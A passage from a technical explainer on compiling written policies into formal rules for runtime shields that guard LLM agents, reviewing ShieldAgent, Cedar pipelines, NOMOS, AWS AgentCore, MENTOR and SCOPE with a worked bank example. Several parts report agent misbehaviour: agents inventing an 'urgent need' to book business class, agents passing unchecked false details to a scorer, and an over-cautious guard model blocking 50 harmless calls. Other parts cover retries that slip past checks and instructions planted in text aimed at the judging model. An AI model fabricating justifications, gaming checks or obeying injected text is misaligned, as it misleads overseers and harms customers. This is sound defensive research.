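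Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 3,110 recorded runs in six web environments, half of them unsafe because of attacks on the agent. It classified 90.4% of runs correctly under one kind of attack and 91.7% under the other. GuardAgent, an earlier system, scored 81.4% and 84.8%, and GPT-4o checking one rule at a time scored 82.0% and 81.6%. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90.1% of the violated rules.

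The paper's headline improvement of 11.3% matches the relative gain over the rule-by-rule method. GuardAgent was slightly better than that method on average, and ShieldAgent beat GuardAgent by about eight percentage points.

These results don't measure how well ShieldAgent extracts rules. The researchers aimed their attacks at policies the system had already extracted, so a rule it missed would probably not have counted as an error. In a live test where ShieldAgent gave feedback to an agent during its tasks, the share of successful GitLab tasks that also complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. Almost half of the successful tasks still broke a rule.

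### When an absolute rule gets a weight

R1 is meant to hold without exception, but ShieldAgent's weights can let an agent break it. Let S₁ be the total weight of the rules that are satisfied if the agent takes an action, and S₀ the total if it doesn't. With the other facts fixed, ShieldAgent's formula gives

P₁ = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₀)  and  P₀ = 1 − P₁

and it allows the action if P₁ − P₀ ≥ ε, where ε is a threshold that the user sets.

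Suppose the caller is unverified. A transfer violates R1, while doing nothing satisfies it. If R1 has weight θ and the other rules are satisfied either way, then

P₁ − P₀ = (1 − e^θ) / (1 + e^θ)

A weight of 3 gives about −0.91 and a weight of 0.2 gives about −0.10. With ε at −0.2, the shield would block the transfer in the first case and allow it in the second.

Setting ε to zero fixes this as long as every rule is a prohibition with a positive weight, since any violation then makes the difference negative. But a rule that requires the action can offset R1. If the manual includes "Complete urgent transfers without delay" with the same weight as R1, an urgent transfer by an unverified caller has a difference of zero and goes through.

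Training may not give R1 a high weight either. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them using labelled traces. If no training trace contains an unverified transfer, R1 is satisfied in every example whether or not the agent acts, so its weight cancels out of P₁ − P₀ and never changes. Rules that are rarely violated are therefore the most likely to keep an arbitrary weight, however serious a violation would be.

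Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false alarms. Weighting is a sensible way to decide which runs a person should review. For blocking transfers, the bank would do better to correct its inaccurate rules and enforce R1 separately, before any weighing.

### What a law can supply

Chen and colleagues name the EU AI Act as a possible input, but their worked examples are about GitLab. The Act would be much harder to turn into rules for an agent because most of its duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. For example, a provider's duty to keep technical documentation doesn't apply to any of the agent's tool calls.

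A deployer's duty can still lead to a rule for the agent. If the bank used an agent to assess loan applications, it would need competent people to oversee the system. It might bar the agent from rejecting an application until a named employee approves the rejection. A shield can enforce that rule, but the rule is the bank's own way of meeting its duty, and an approval record wouldn't show that the employee was competent or read the file. Some of the Act's prohibitions concern what a system does, such as its ban on certain manipulative techniques, but a tool call rarely shows whether a technique is manipulative.

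So the useful thing to extract from the Act is a list of duties and who is responsible for each. People at the bank would then have to design the agent's rules.

### Compiling a medical policy into Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline from the company Sondera that writes policies in Cedar, an access-control language. A program first uses the tool definitions to build a schema, which lists the permitted actions and their argument types. Gemini 3 Pro then writes a set of policies from the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents.

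Two critics review the draft. One is deterministic and uses Cedar's tools to find syntax errors, names missing from the schema, conflicting policies and policies that have no effect. It can return errors to the generator up to three times. The other is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges whether the policies match the meaning of the original text. A second call to the same model checks that judgement.

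The test used a medical policy of 88 rules. Hong and colleagues had generated the policy with language models and hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy restrictions from the code of the tools Hong and colleagues had built, because the policy text doesn't contain them. They then replayed recorded runs through Cedar to see which runs it would have blocked.

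They conclude that their policies cover substantially more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded checks do, but give no number. The published Cedar rules cite 17 numbered clauses of the policy. A clause can contain several rules, so 17 clauses could amount to more or fewer than 23 rules. Comments in the code also mention later cleanups, so the published set may differ from the generator's first output.

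### Coverage or over-blocking?

The table shows how many runs Cedar blocked on ordinary tasks, in which no one tried to manipulate the agent. A write here is a request to add something to a patient's record. The last column is the paper's totals minus its figures for runs with a write.

| Agent's tools | Runs with a write, blocked | Runs without a write, blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
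| Typed tools | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Typed tools with the hand-coded checks | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |

Mondl and colleagues report totals in which Cedar, with the typed tools alone, blocked 94 runs that had no write. This contradicts their statement that Cedar cannot block such runs.

Mondl and colleagues treat the blocks as violations that the hand-coded checks missed. Some surely are, because an agent that orders a drug without the required confirmation has broken the policy. But the test measured coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job. Hong and colleagues reported that 67% of the 300 tasks, or about 200, succeeded with their checks on. Cedar left only 133 runs unblocked, so if Mondl and colleagues replayed the same runs, it must have blocked at least 67 successful ones. A successful run can still break a rule, so not all of these blocks were mistakes.

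The paper's count of how often each rule fired gives a better idea of what went wrong.

| Rule | Times fired | Why some blocks are doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity before a write | 416 | It tests the same flag as the confirmation rule |
| Get confirmation before a write | 416 | It tests the same flag as the identity rule |
| Stop after a tool error | 346 | It blocks every kind of call, including harmless reads |
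| An order's priority must be "stat" (immediate) | 280 | It comes from the tools' code, not the policy |
| Don't retry a failed write | 173 | It omits the policy's exception for retries that are known to be safe |
| Request no more than 50 records | 139 | The policy only asks the agent to retrieve what it needs |
| Don't enter a duplicate | 89 | The policy lets the user confirm that a new entry is intended |

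The top two rules account for 30% of all denials, but they count the same missing confirmation twice. If no user was available to reply in the recorded runs, no write could have passed either rule. Another third of the denials come from rules copied from the tools' code, so those denials don't measure how well the pipeline translated the policy.

The "stat" rule also conflicts with a rule that does come from the policy and forbids urgent priority unless the user asked for it. A routine order can satisfy both rules only if the doctor leaves the priority blank. A check for policies that can never be satisfied wouldn't detect this conflict, because an urgent order that the user requested satisfies both rules.

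The error rule might block the agent permanently. It blocks every call while the error flag is set, so if only a successful call can clear the flag, the agent can never clear it.

These figures don't show what share of the blocks were wrong. But a policy set that stops 94% to 100% of ordinary runs that include a write would be unusable unless agents could easily obtain the missing confirmations and fix their calls. Testing whether they can would require live runs with a user who can reply. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers turn protections off when policies are too restrictive.

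### Rules that defeat their own purpose

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often extraction produces rules like these. Their system translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool for unauthenticated users, including the two tools that authenticate them. It also required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Other rules depended on arguments that the tool doesn't take.

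NOMOS checks each rule against the list of tools and their arguments before using it, without calling a language model. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13% of the 53 for a retailer. They were still necessary with a larger model, because six of its 91 candidates also depended on arguments that didn't exist.

A second test checks for over-blocking. NOMOS replays the rules on recorded runs of an unprotected agent and flags any rule-tool pairing that would have refused at least 90% of the calls in successful runs. During development, one pairing refused 95.9%. The same rule did no harm on another tool, so the problem was where the rule was applied. The bank could run this test whenever it has recordings of its agent, though a person should review each flag, since successful runs sometimes break rules. Sondera's confirmation rules would be obvious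 candidates for this review.

With the final rules in place, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's calls that changed data, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. The airline agent also made fewer such calls, down from 353 to 116, but it completed tasks more reliably on repeated attempts. Yu and colleagues counted violations using a hand-coded version of the policy, which gives stronger evidence than using the rules under test.

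### Amazon's authoring service

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the service became generally available in March 2026, with translation into Cedar. The newer version writes Dogwood and works in four steps:

1. Split the document into single rules.
2. Set aside the rules that Dogwood can't enforce.
3. Translate the rest, using a schema that AWS generates from the agent's tools.
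4. Compile each policy, and return any errors to the translator for a limited number of rounds.

Splitting a document into rules makes each rule easier to translate but can separate it from its context. AWS shows the owner each policy next to the single rule it came from, which makes a lost condition easy to spot. But the owner of the bank's manual couldn't tell from this view that R2 also covers fee reversals, unless the first step had already added the definition from page 2 to the rule.

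Rules from different pages can also interact after translation. AWS's service writes its version of R1 as a `permit`. An action needs to match only one `permit`, so a second one from a later page could allow a transfer without the identity check.

Another of AWS's examples caps the "total amount transferred" over 12 hours. The translation adds up every attempt, including transfers the shield blocked. If the bank translated R3 this way, a blocked request for $6,000 would use up the $5,000 allowance and stop a later transfer of $100. AWS says counting attempts is the safer interpretation and advises customers to specify whether they mean attempted or completed transfers.

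A bank can look for such surprises before they affect customers, because AWS lets it log the policy's decisions without enforcing them.

### Comparing the systems

| System | Input | Output | Human review | What the published results measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGuard | Policy document, tool and data schemas | Python code | Optional, of the links and the code | Relevant passages found, and 61 handwritten tests |
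| ShieldAgent | Laws, company policies and users' own rules | Weighted LTL rules | Optional, after refinement | Classification of recorded runs |
| Sondera's pipeline | Agent instructions, tool definitions and policy documents | Cedar | No required step | Share of recorded runs blocked |
| NOMOS | Policy document and tool schemas | Rules for a deterministic shield | No required step | Violations and task success |
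| AWS's service | Prose rules and a tool schema | Dogwood, previously Cedar | The owner compares each policy with its rule | Worked examples only |

Only ToolGuard's test compares the system's output with a handmade list of everything it should have found. The other results could look good even if extraction had missed several rules, as long as the test cases didn't depend on those rules. Yu and colleagues note that FORGE, the shield from Palumbo and colleagues, does check whether its translated rules cover the source clauses.

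The bank could do a simple version of this by numbering every sentence in the manual and requiring the extractor to label each one as a rule for the agent, a rule for someone else, a definition, an exception or commentary. The extractor may still choose the wrong label, but if it skips page 2, its output will have a gap in the numbering.

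## Deciding when a proposition is true

Even correct formulas can't block an action until software determines which propositions are true at each step. Researchers who train agents on multi-stage tasks call this software a labelling function. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines it as a mapping from an action and the situations before and after it to the set of propositions that hold. The bank's labelling function would mark verified(17) as true after a successful identity check on account 17.

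### Where the truth values come from

A truth value can come from a call's arguments, a tool's result, a database or a judgement about free text.

Tool-call arguments are the easiest to read, but the formula and the tool have to use the same units, as AWS points out. If the refund tool counted in cents, a translation of R2 that tested for amounts above 500 would require a supervisor's approval for a $6 refund. Arguments also contain only what the agent wrote. Anand and colleagues tested agents on a travel policy that allows business class on short flights only for an urgent business need. When the booking tool rejected business class and mentioned this exception, agents without a shield often invented an urgent need. Their shield, MENTOR, takes the urgency from the user's original request instead.

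A tool's result is better evidence than the arguments the agent passes to a tool, because the agent can't write the result. In one benchmark, the agent had to look up facts such as a patient's insurance status and pass them to a registration tool, but the scorer never checked the arguments. Anand and colleagues found that in 68% of the runs scored as successes for Qwen3 without a shield, the agent had registered a patient with details that didn't match the lookups. A shield that read "insurance valid" from the registration call would miss the same mismatches.

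A database can supply facts from outside the session, such as R3's running total. But if two sessions propose a $3,000 transfer from the same account at the same time, both may read a total of zero, and $6,000 leaves the account. The bank can prevent this by reserving the amount in the ledger as soon as the shield approves a transfer.

The table assigns the bank policy's propositions to these sources. R6 has no row because it names no action or event.

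| Rule | Proposition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The agent transfers money from account a | Arguments |
| R1 | An identity check for account a succeeded | Tool result |
| R2 | The refund exceeds $500 | Arguments |
| R2 | A supervisor approved this charge | Tool result or database |
| R3 | The transfer would take the day's total above $5,000 | Arguments and database |
| R4 | The email's recipient may not read the data in it | Arguments and database |
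| R4 | A typed reply reveals another customer's information | Free text |
| R5 | The agent offers compensation | Free text |
| R5 | The customer explicitly asks for it | Free text |

R5 depends entirely on judging free text. The agent makes offers and the customer makes requests by writing messages, so neither proposition in G (offer → O asks) has a field that a program can read. Even after the owner settles how explicit a request must be, a classifier or a language model has to decide whether each message meets that standard.

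### Turning a score into true or false

A classifier usually returns a number, and the proposition counts as true if the number reaches a threshold. AWS's check for Social Security numbers in dispute descriptions, for example, has a default threshold of 0.2. The check scores each detected item separately, according to AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, and the policy applies the threshold to the highest score.

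Suppose the bank tries three thresholds on five descriptions. The scores are invented.

| The description includes | Score | At 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Social Security number, labelled as one | 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A Social Security number without dashes | 0.60 | Blocked | Blocked | **Allowed** |
| A Social Security number in a list of other figures | 0.30 | Blocked | **Allowed** | **Allowed** |
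| A nine-digit case reference | 0.40 | **Blocked** | Allowed | Allowed |
| A date and an amount | 0.05 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. A threshold of 0.2 catches every Social Security number but also blocks a customer who quoted a case reference. Raising it to 0.5 unblocks that customer but lets one real number through. At 0.8, the check misses another number with no further benefit.

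The policy also has to specify what happens when a score equals the threshold. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a generated check for violent content that also uses 0.2 but blocks only scores above it.

The right threshold depends on the harm each error does. Let p be the probability that a description contains a Social Security number, M the harm of missing one, and F the harm of a wrongful block. Allowing the dispute has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so blocking is better when

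p > F / (F + M)

A threshold of 0.2 is right if a miss does four times as much harm as a wrongful block. This assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the descriptions scoring 0.2 contain a number. A classifier's raw scores are often not calibrated.

When violations are rare, even an accurate check is usually wrong when it blocks something. Suppose 10 of 10,000 descriptions contain a Social Security number, and the check catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then blocks about 109 descriptions, only nine of which contain a Social Security number.

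### How errors add up

A false-alarm rate of 1% per call sounds low, but an agent may make dozens of calls in a session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 50 permitted calls is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

so about 39% of such sessions would have one.

A language model's errors are often not independent, because a model that misreads a rule may misread it every time. In one run that Anand and colleagues describe, DynaGuard, a shield in which a model judges each call, blocked 50 calls in a row. The model required the user's confirmation before every action, including harmless lookups, although the manual required it only for certain actions. If all the errors came in sessions like this, a 1% error rate would affect only one session in 100, but the agent would get nothing done in that session.

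The chance that a forbidden message gets through grows with each retry. If a check misses forbidden messages 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits ten versions of a forbidden message has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the check, since rewording a message is a natural response to a refusal.

### Errors that outlast their step

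Under R1's formula, G (transfer(a) → O verified(a)), verified(a) has to be true only once. A single false "identity verified" therefore allows every later transfer from that account in the session, whereas a wrong verdict about a Social Security number affects one dispute.

This could happen if the identity tool returned free text and a model classified "details match, awaiting passcode" as a success. The shield would store the wrong result and never recheck the text. If the model made this mistake in 1% of messages, the calculation above would give a 39% chance that a caller who never passed a check could transfer money after 50 messages. The opposite error does less damage, since the agent can repeat a check the model failed to recognise. A time limit on verification also helps, because the wrong result then expires.

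*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a similar problem in a simulated mining task. The agent must find gold and take it to a depot, but it can't always tell gold from a less valuable mineral. If it wrongly concludes that it has gold, it may go to the depot and fail the task. A more robust agent might dig in several places first.

An alternative is to track how likely each stage of the task is, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does. For R1, let b be the probability that the caller has already passed a check, and p the probability that the latest event is a successful check. The updated probability is

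b′ = b + (1 − b)p

If the tool's first reply is a success with probability 0.9, b rises from 0 to 0.9. A bank that required 0.99 would make the agent check again, and a second reply with the same probability would raise b to 0.99. But this formula holds only if the two errors are independent, and a model that misread the first reply could easily misread an identical second one. The paper uses its probabilities to calculate an average reward for training, where occasional failures matter less, but a bank would need a minimum probability for each transfer.

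Even if every judgement is right, the record of events may be wrong. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies which temporal properties a monitor can still check when it receives events through an unreliable channel. The table applies the four kinds of disturbance in the paper's logic to R1 and R3.

| Disturbance | Effect on R1 | Effect on R3 |
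|---|---|---|
| An event appears twice | None | The total counts a transfer twice, so the shield may block a permitted one |
| An event goes missing | A lost identity check blocks a permitted transfer | A lost transfer makes the total too low |
| Two neighbouring events swap places | Wrong verdict if they are the check and the transfer | Usually none |
| One event replaces another | Either kind of error | Either kind of error |

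A misjudged proposition belongs in the last row. This kind of error is the hardest to protect against because any formula that depends on the proposition can give the wrong answer.

### How well language models judge propositions

MENTOR uses a language model, called the labeller, to convert free text into structured facts. For each tool that returns prose, the specification lists a few labels, such as "under 500 km" and "500 km or more". The labeller picks one or none, and ordinary code then applies the rules.

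Anand and colleagues measured how the labeller affected agents' success but not how many of its labels were right. The closest figure to an accuracy rate comes from when they prepared the training data. They paraphrased 160 texts three times each, and GPT-4.1 gave 441 of the 480 paraphrases (92%) the same label as the original. This measures consistency more than accuracy, since the original label could be wrong and a paraphrase could change the meaning.

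The choice of labeller mattered greatly in one domain, which includes tasks about treating patients, but made little difference on retail tasks. In the first domain, an agent using the small model Gemma 4 completed 79% of the tasks on all three attempts when GPT-4.1 was the labeller, and 62% with GPT-4.1 mini. With open-weight labellers that had no special training, the figure was between 5% and 9%. Without a shield, the same agent completed 23% on all five attempts, which is a harder test, so a shield with a poor labeller was worse than no shield. Using a small Qwen3 model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised the figure to 60%.

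Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, break a whole policy into narrow questions for a small model and leave the rest to ordinary code. A program for R5 might work like this:

1. Code selects the customer's messages that came before the agent's offer.
2. The model answers two questions about each message: "Does the customer ask for something?" and "Is it money?"
3. Code reports a violation if no message gets "yes" to both.

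SCOPE writes such programs automatically. It starts with a single question that contains the whole policy, and runs it on examples that people have labelled. Claude Opus 4.8 traces each wrong verdict to a question or to the code, and revises the program. It also writes new examples to expose differences between the program and the policy. A separate call to Opus 4.8 labels each new example without seeing the intended answer, and SCOPE keeps the example only if the label matches that answer.

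Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks. The last row of the table shows how well two sets of answers overlap, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Task | GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | GPT-5.4 nano with SCOPE | GPT-5.5 with reasoning, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an automated critic of coaching messages | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Check whether an agent escalated a complaint correctly | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
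| Check a plan inside a long agent trace | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Identify which dashboard tiles a user means | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Breaking up the policy clearly helps a weak model, but the strong model did better on every task when the policy was left whole. SCOPE's lead over other methods was smaller than it appears in the table. AFlow, another system that generates programs, scored 0.86 on the escalation task, slightly above SCOPE. About one in six of SCOPE's verdicts on the first three tasks was wrong. That is too many for a shield that blocks calls without review, but a bank could use such a program to pick out conversations for staff to read.

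SCOPE's verdicts were also more consistent. According to InfoQ, Cedar always gives the same answer for the same request, and auditing relies on this. A policy loses that property if it calls a model whose answers may vary. On the dashboard task, two open-weight models running SCOPE's programs changed their answer on 5% to 7% of examples over five runs. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the whole policy, changed theirs on 37% and 26%. But a program can be consistent and still wrong, and Mazza and Levi acknowledge that SCOPE's correctness depends on how Opus 4.8 interprets the policy.

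### What each remedy guarantees

A shield can give a proposition a third value, "unknown", when the evidence is missing or inconclusive, and deny any call unless its formula is true. In three-valued logic, the negation of an unknown proposition is also unknown. If the list of frozen accounts is offline, both frozen(a) and ¬frozen(a) are unknown, so the shield blocks a transfer that requires ¬frozen(a). A gap in the records therefore never causes the shield to allow a call. The shield can still allow a harmful call if a proposition is wrongly marked true or false, and an outage blocks legitimate calls that depend on the missing records.

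Wording a rule carefully can have the same effect without a third value. One of MENTOR's example rules forbids flights on a route after a distance check returns "under 500 km". If the labeller can't find a label, the "under 500 km" proposition stays false and the rule doesn't block the flight. A rule that allows flights only after a result of "500 km or more" would block it.

The bank can also set different thresholds for propositions that permit an action and propositions that forbid one. "The customer asks for compensation" permits an offer, so the bank might require a score of at least 0.9 to treat it as true. "The text contains a Social Security number" forbids a call, so a threshold of 0.2 makes more sense. If the same proposition permits one action and forbids another, the bank can use both thresholds and treat scores between them as unknown. This makes the shield more cautious, but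 it doesn't limit the error rate unless someone has measured how often the classifier is wrong at each threshold.

To calibrate the scores, the bank has people label a sample of past messages and adjusts the scores until they match how often messages with those scores were real requests. About 90% of messages that score 0.9 should then be real requests, as long as future messages resemble the sample. Calibration still doesn't show whether any particular message is a request.

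Conformal prediction, described earlier for translations, also works here. The shield treats the proposition as true if the classifier's set of answers is {asked}, and as unknown if it is {asked, not asked}. To keep the chance of any error in 50 judgements to at most 5%, the bank can set the accepted error rate α to 0.1% for each judgement, even if the errors aren't independent. But α = 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled examples, because with fewer the method has to return both answers every time.

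The guarantee holds only on average, so it means little when violations are rare. If only one description in 1,000 contains a Social Security number, a classifier that always outputs "no number" is right 99.9% of the time. The bank should therefore calibrate separately on descriptions that do contain one.

Replacing the judgement with a recorded event gives the strongest guarantee. AgentSpec, the rule language in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), can require the user's confirmation before an action. For R5, the bank's app could show a "Request compensation" button and set asks to true only when the customer presses it. The app has to record the press itself, because the agent could misreport it. It is then certain that someone pressed the button, but not that they understood it. As with the earlier request form, requests made in the chat don't count,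 and the agent's offers are still free text.

### Text written to mislead the classifier

A classifier that fails on 1% of ordinary messages may fail far more often against a customer who searches for messages that get past it. Calibration and conformal prediction don't help here, because both rely on new messages resembling the labelled ones.

AWS warns that language models also don't robustly separate commands from data, and advises customers to treat the model that runs an agent as untrusted. A model that judges messages has the same weakness, since the text it judges may contain instructions addressed to it. The risk extends to documents and web pages, whose authors may want to influence the agent.

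MENTOR and SCOPE restrict the model to a fixed list of labels. Misleading text then can't make the model produce anything outside the list, but it may still make the model choose the wrong label. To make an attack harder, though not impossible, the bank can limit the number of attempts, show the model only the passage it needs, and send repeated near-misses to a person.

The bank should therefore decide how much can depend on a judgement by considering what a customer would gain from manipulating it. Under R5, a deceptive customer might get a compensation payment, which the bank can cap. Under R1, the same deception could let someone empty another person's account, so verified(a) should be true only if the identity tool has confirmed it, whatever the caller writes.

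## Common translation errors and how they show

A formula can encode the wrong rule even when each proposition in it is true exactly when it should be. The mistake is often a single word or symbol. Each error below comes with a short trace on which the wrong and right formulas give different results.

### Attempts, outcomes and lost links

R1 requires a successful identity check before a transfer. Suppose the translator instead uses checked(a), which is true when the agent requests a check for account a:

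- Wrong: G (transfer(a) → O checked(a))
- Right: G (transfer(a) → O verified(a))

If the agent requests a check for account 17, the check fails, and the agent transfers $400 from the account anyway, only the right formula rejects the trace. In Dogwood, `request` matches the call and `response` matches a result from the tool. Matching `response` isn't enough, because the identity tool also returns a result when the caller fails the check, so AWS also requires the result to be "verified".

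The same confusion can block too much. Suppose the agent must wait a minute between transfers from an account, and completed(a) is true when a transfer from a has gone through:

- Wrong: G (transfer(a) → ¬O≤1min transfer(a))
- Right: G (transfer(a) → ¬O≤1min completed(a))

A single transfer is enough to tell these formulas apart. "In the last minute" includes the present step, so under the wrong formula each transfer blocks itself. AWS warns that a waiting period written with `request` would forbid the action permanently.

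For R2, the translator can lose the link between the approval and the refund. Below, "approved" with no charge attached is true when a supervisor approves any charge:

- Wrong: G (large-refund(c) → O approved)
- Right: G (large-refund(c) → O approved(c))

If the supervisor approves charge 8 and the agent refunds $900 on charge 9, a formula that doesn't match the approval to the charge will accept the refund. Some rules must match more than one detail. In an example from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if an approval matches both the stock and the number of shares. Without the match on number, approval to sell 10 shares would permit a sale of 10,000.

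### Three transfers at once

R3 caps the total that leaves an account in a day, so the translator has to decide which earlier transfers count. Completed transfers seem the natural choice, but an agent can issue several calls in parallel. InfoQ reports AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that an agent requests before any of them settles:

- Wrong: G (transfer(a) → completed-total(a, 24h) + amount ≤ 5000)
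- Right: G (transfer(a) → requested-total(a, 24h) ≤ 5000)

Here "amount" is the size of the proposed transfer, which the requested total already includes.

| Event | Completed transfers plus this one | Requested transfers, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests transfer 1 | $2,000, allowed | $2,000, allowed |
| Agent requests transfer 2 | $2,000, allowed | $4,000, allowed |
| Agent requests transfer 3 | $2,000, allowed | **$6,000, blocked** |
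| The allowed transfers settle | $6,000 has left the account | $4,000 has left the account |

If the agent waited for each transfer to settle, the formulas would give the same result, because the completed total would be $4,000 when it requested the third. If the translator also forgot to add the proposed amount to that total, the cap on completed transfers would fail even if the agent waited.

If the check adds up requests, a $3,000 transfer that the receiving bank rejects still uses up $3,000 of the customer's allowance, even though the money never leaves. Reserving the amount in the ledger, as suggested earlier, avoids both problems if the customer's bank releases the reservation when a transfer fails.

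AWS's guide to writing policies says denied requests also count towards Dogwood's total, but AWS's documentation says the service records a denied call as an "error", not a "request". The bank would have to test which is right.

Parallel calls can also bypass approval requirements. AWS's policy for single-use approvals checks only for completed transfers, so one approval would cover two transfers requested together.

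### "No more than", "until" and "always"

R3 allows "no more than $5,000", which includes exactly $5,000:

- Wrong: G (transfer(a) → sent(a, 24h) < 5000)
- Right: G (transfer(a) → sent(a, 24h) ≤ 5000)

The two give different results when a customer transfers exactly $5,000. The opposite error is too permissive. If a policy requires approval for refunds of "at least $500" but the formula checks only those above $500, a $500 refund goes through without approval. Such cases are probably common, since people like round numbers.

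"Until" causes trouble because LTL's version is strong, meaning that the second event has to happen. The weak version, p W q, is also true if p stays true to the end of the trace. For R1, read as "no transfer until verified":

- Wrong: ¬transfer(a) U verified(a)
- Right: ¬transfer(a) W verified(a)

The earlier example, in which a caller asks about opening hours and hangs up, violates only the wrong formula. A shield that only blocks the agent's calls wouldn't react, since none of them breaks the rule. But a shield that keeps the session open until the agent has met every duty would require an identity check for every account at the bank, because the formula applies to each account separately.

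People also disagree about whether the first condition has to stop. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast two readings of "x until y", one of which requires x to become false when y becomes true. LTL doesn't require this. Suppose the bank must keep a disputed account frozen until a review ends, and then unfreeze it:

- Wrong: frozen(a) U reviewed(a)
- Right: frozen(a) U (reviewed(a) ∧ ¬frozen(a))

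The wrong formula accepts a trace in which the review ends and the account stays frozen.

Leaving out "always" is worse, because the formula then applies only to the first step:

- Wrong: transfer(a) → O verified(a)
- Right: G (transfer(a) → O verified(a))

If a formula applies the verification rule only at the first step, it accepts a run in which the agent reads a balance at step 1 and makes an unverified transfer at step 2. A translator can't make this mistake in Cedar or Dogwood because they evaluate the policies on every request.

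### A condition that can never hold

Suppose the bank adds a rule that after a customer reports a stolen card, transfers from that account need a supervisor's clearance. Let stolen(a) be true at the step when the customer makes the report, and cleared(a) when the supervisor clears the account:

- Wrong: G ((stolen(a) ∧ transfer(a)) → O cleared(a))
- Right: G ((O stolen(a) ∧ transfer(a)) → O cleared(a))

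Each step of the trace contains one event, so the report and the transfer never happen at the same step. The condition in the wrong formula is therefore always false, which makes the "if … then" statement true at every step. The formula accepts every trace, including one where the customer reports a stolen card and the agent then transfers $400 without clearance. A program that looks for formulas that are always true will miss this one unless it excludes traces where events share a step.

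### Exceptions, missing rules and defaults

Suppose the manual lists R1 to R3 and then adds, "This does not apply to standing orders." The owner meant R1, but the translator attaches the exception to R3, the nearest rule:

- Wrong: G (transfer(a) → O verified(a)) and G ((transfer(a) ∧ ¬standing(a)) → sent(a, 24h) ≤ 5000)
- Right: G ((transfer(a) ∧ ¬standing(a)) → O verified(a)) and G (transfer(a) → sent(a, 24h) ≤ 5000)

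The wrong pair causes two errors. It blocks a $900 overnight rent payment because there is no caller to verify, and it allows a $7,000 standing order once a caller has passed an identity check.

A translator can also miss a rule completely:

- Wrong: no formula for R3
- Right: G (transfer(a) → sent(a, 24h) ≤ 5000)

A verified caller who transfers $9,000 separates these.

A list of permissions is easy to lose in this way. Suppose the policy states that the agent may read balances, make transfers and issue refunds. Its authors assumed that everything else was forbidden, but the sentence itself forbids nothing, so a translator may write no formula for it. Let "call" be true whenever the agent calls a tool:

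- Wrong: no formula, so the shield allows every tool
- Right: G (call → (read-balance ∨ transfer ∨ refund))

If a developer later adds a tool for closing accounts, the agent can use it unless a formula forbids it. Cedar and Dogwood deny by default, so three `permit` policies would express the list correctly. However, a team that writes a single `permit` for all tools and relies on `forbid` policies for the rest has changed the default back to allow.

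### Which errors get noticed

| Error | Effect | How it is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| A requested identity check counts as a passed one | Permissive | Someone reports stolen money |
| A transfer blocks itself | Restrictive | The first transfer fails |
| Approval of one charge unlocks another | Permissive | An auditor compares refunds with approvals |
| The cap counts only completed transfers | Permissive | The ledger shows more than $5,000 leaving in a day |
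| The cap excludes exactly $5,000 | Restrictive | A customer complains |
| "Until" requires an identity check | Restrictive | Harmless sessions fail an audit or can't end |
| "Until" lets a freeze continue | Permissive | The account's owner complains |
| "Always" is missing | Permissive | The rule almost never blocks anything |
| A condition can never hold | Permissive | The rule never blocks anything |
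| The exception is on R3 instead of R1 | Both | Rent payments fail, while large standing orders go through |
| R3 is missing | Permissive | The ledger shows more than $5,000 leaving in a day |
| The default is to allow | Permissive | The agent uses a tool nobody meant it to have |

Restrictive errors stop people from getting something they want, so somebody usually complains. Most permissive errors look like ordinary successful transactions. A customer who gets a $900 refund without the right approval has no reason to report it, and a thief who finds the gap will want to keep it secret. Unless the bank checks its records, it may learn of the error only after losing money.

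User feedback will therefore mainly correct restrictive errors. Suppose the bank starts with ten errors of each kind and fixes whatever customers report. A year later it may have almost no restrictive errors left but still have nearly all the permissive ones. Complaints will have dwindled, and the bank could easily mistake this for a sign that the translation is right.

Feedback can make the specification more permissive than the policy, because customers may complain as much when R2 correctly blocks them as when a faulty formula does. If a customer can't transfer exactly $5,000, changing "<" to "≤" fixes the formula, but raising the limit to $6,000 would also satisfy the customer. Whoever handles the complaint should check the written policy before loosening the formula.

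This argument depends on people's incentives, and it has exceptions. The formula that lets a freeze continue is permissive, but the account's owner will complain because the rule exists for the owner's benefit. A restrictive error can also go unnoticed if the agent gives up or works around the block without telling the customer. Severe over-blocking, like that of Sondera's medical policies, is easier to notice.

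### Errors people make

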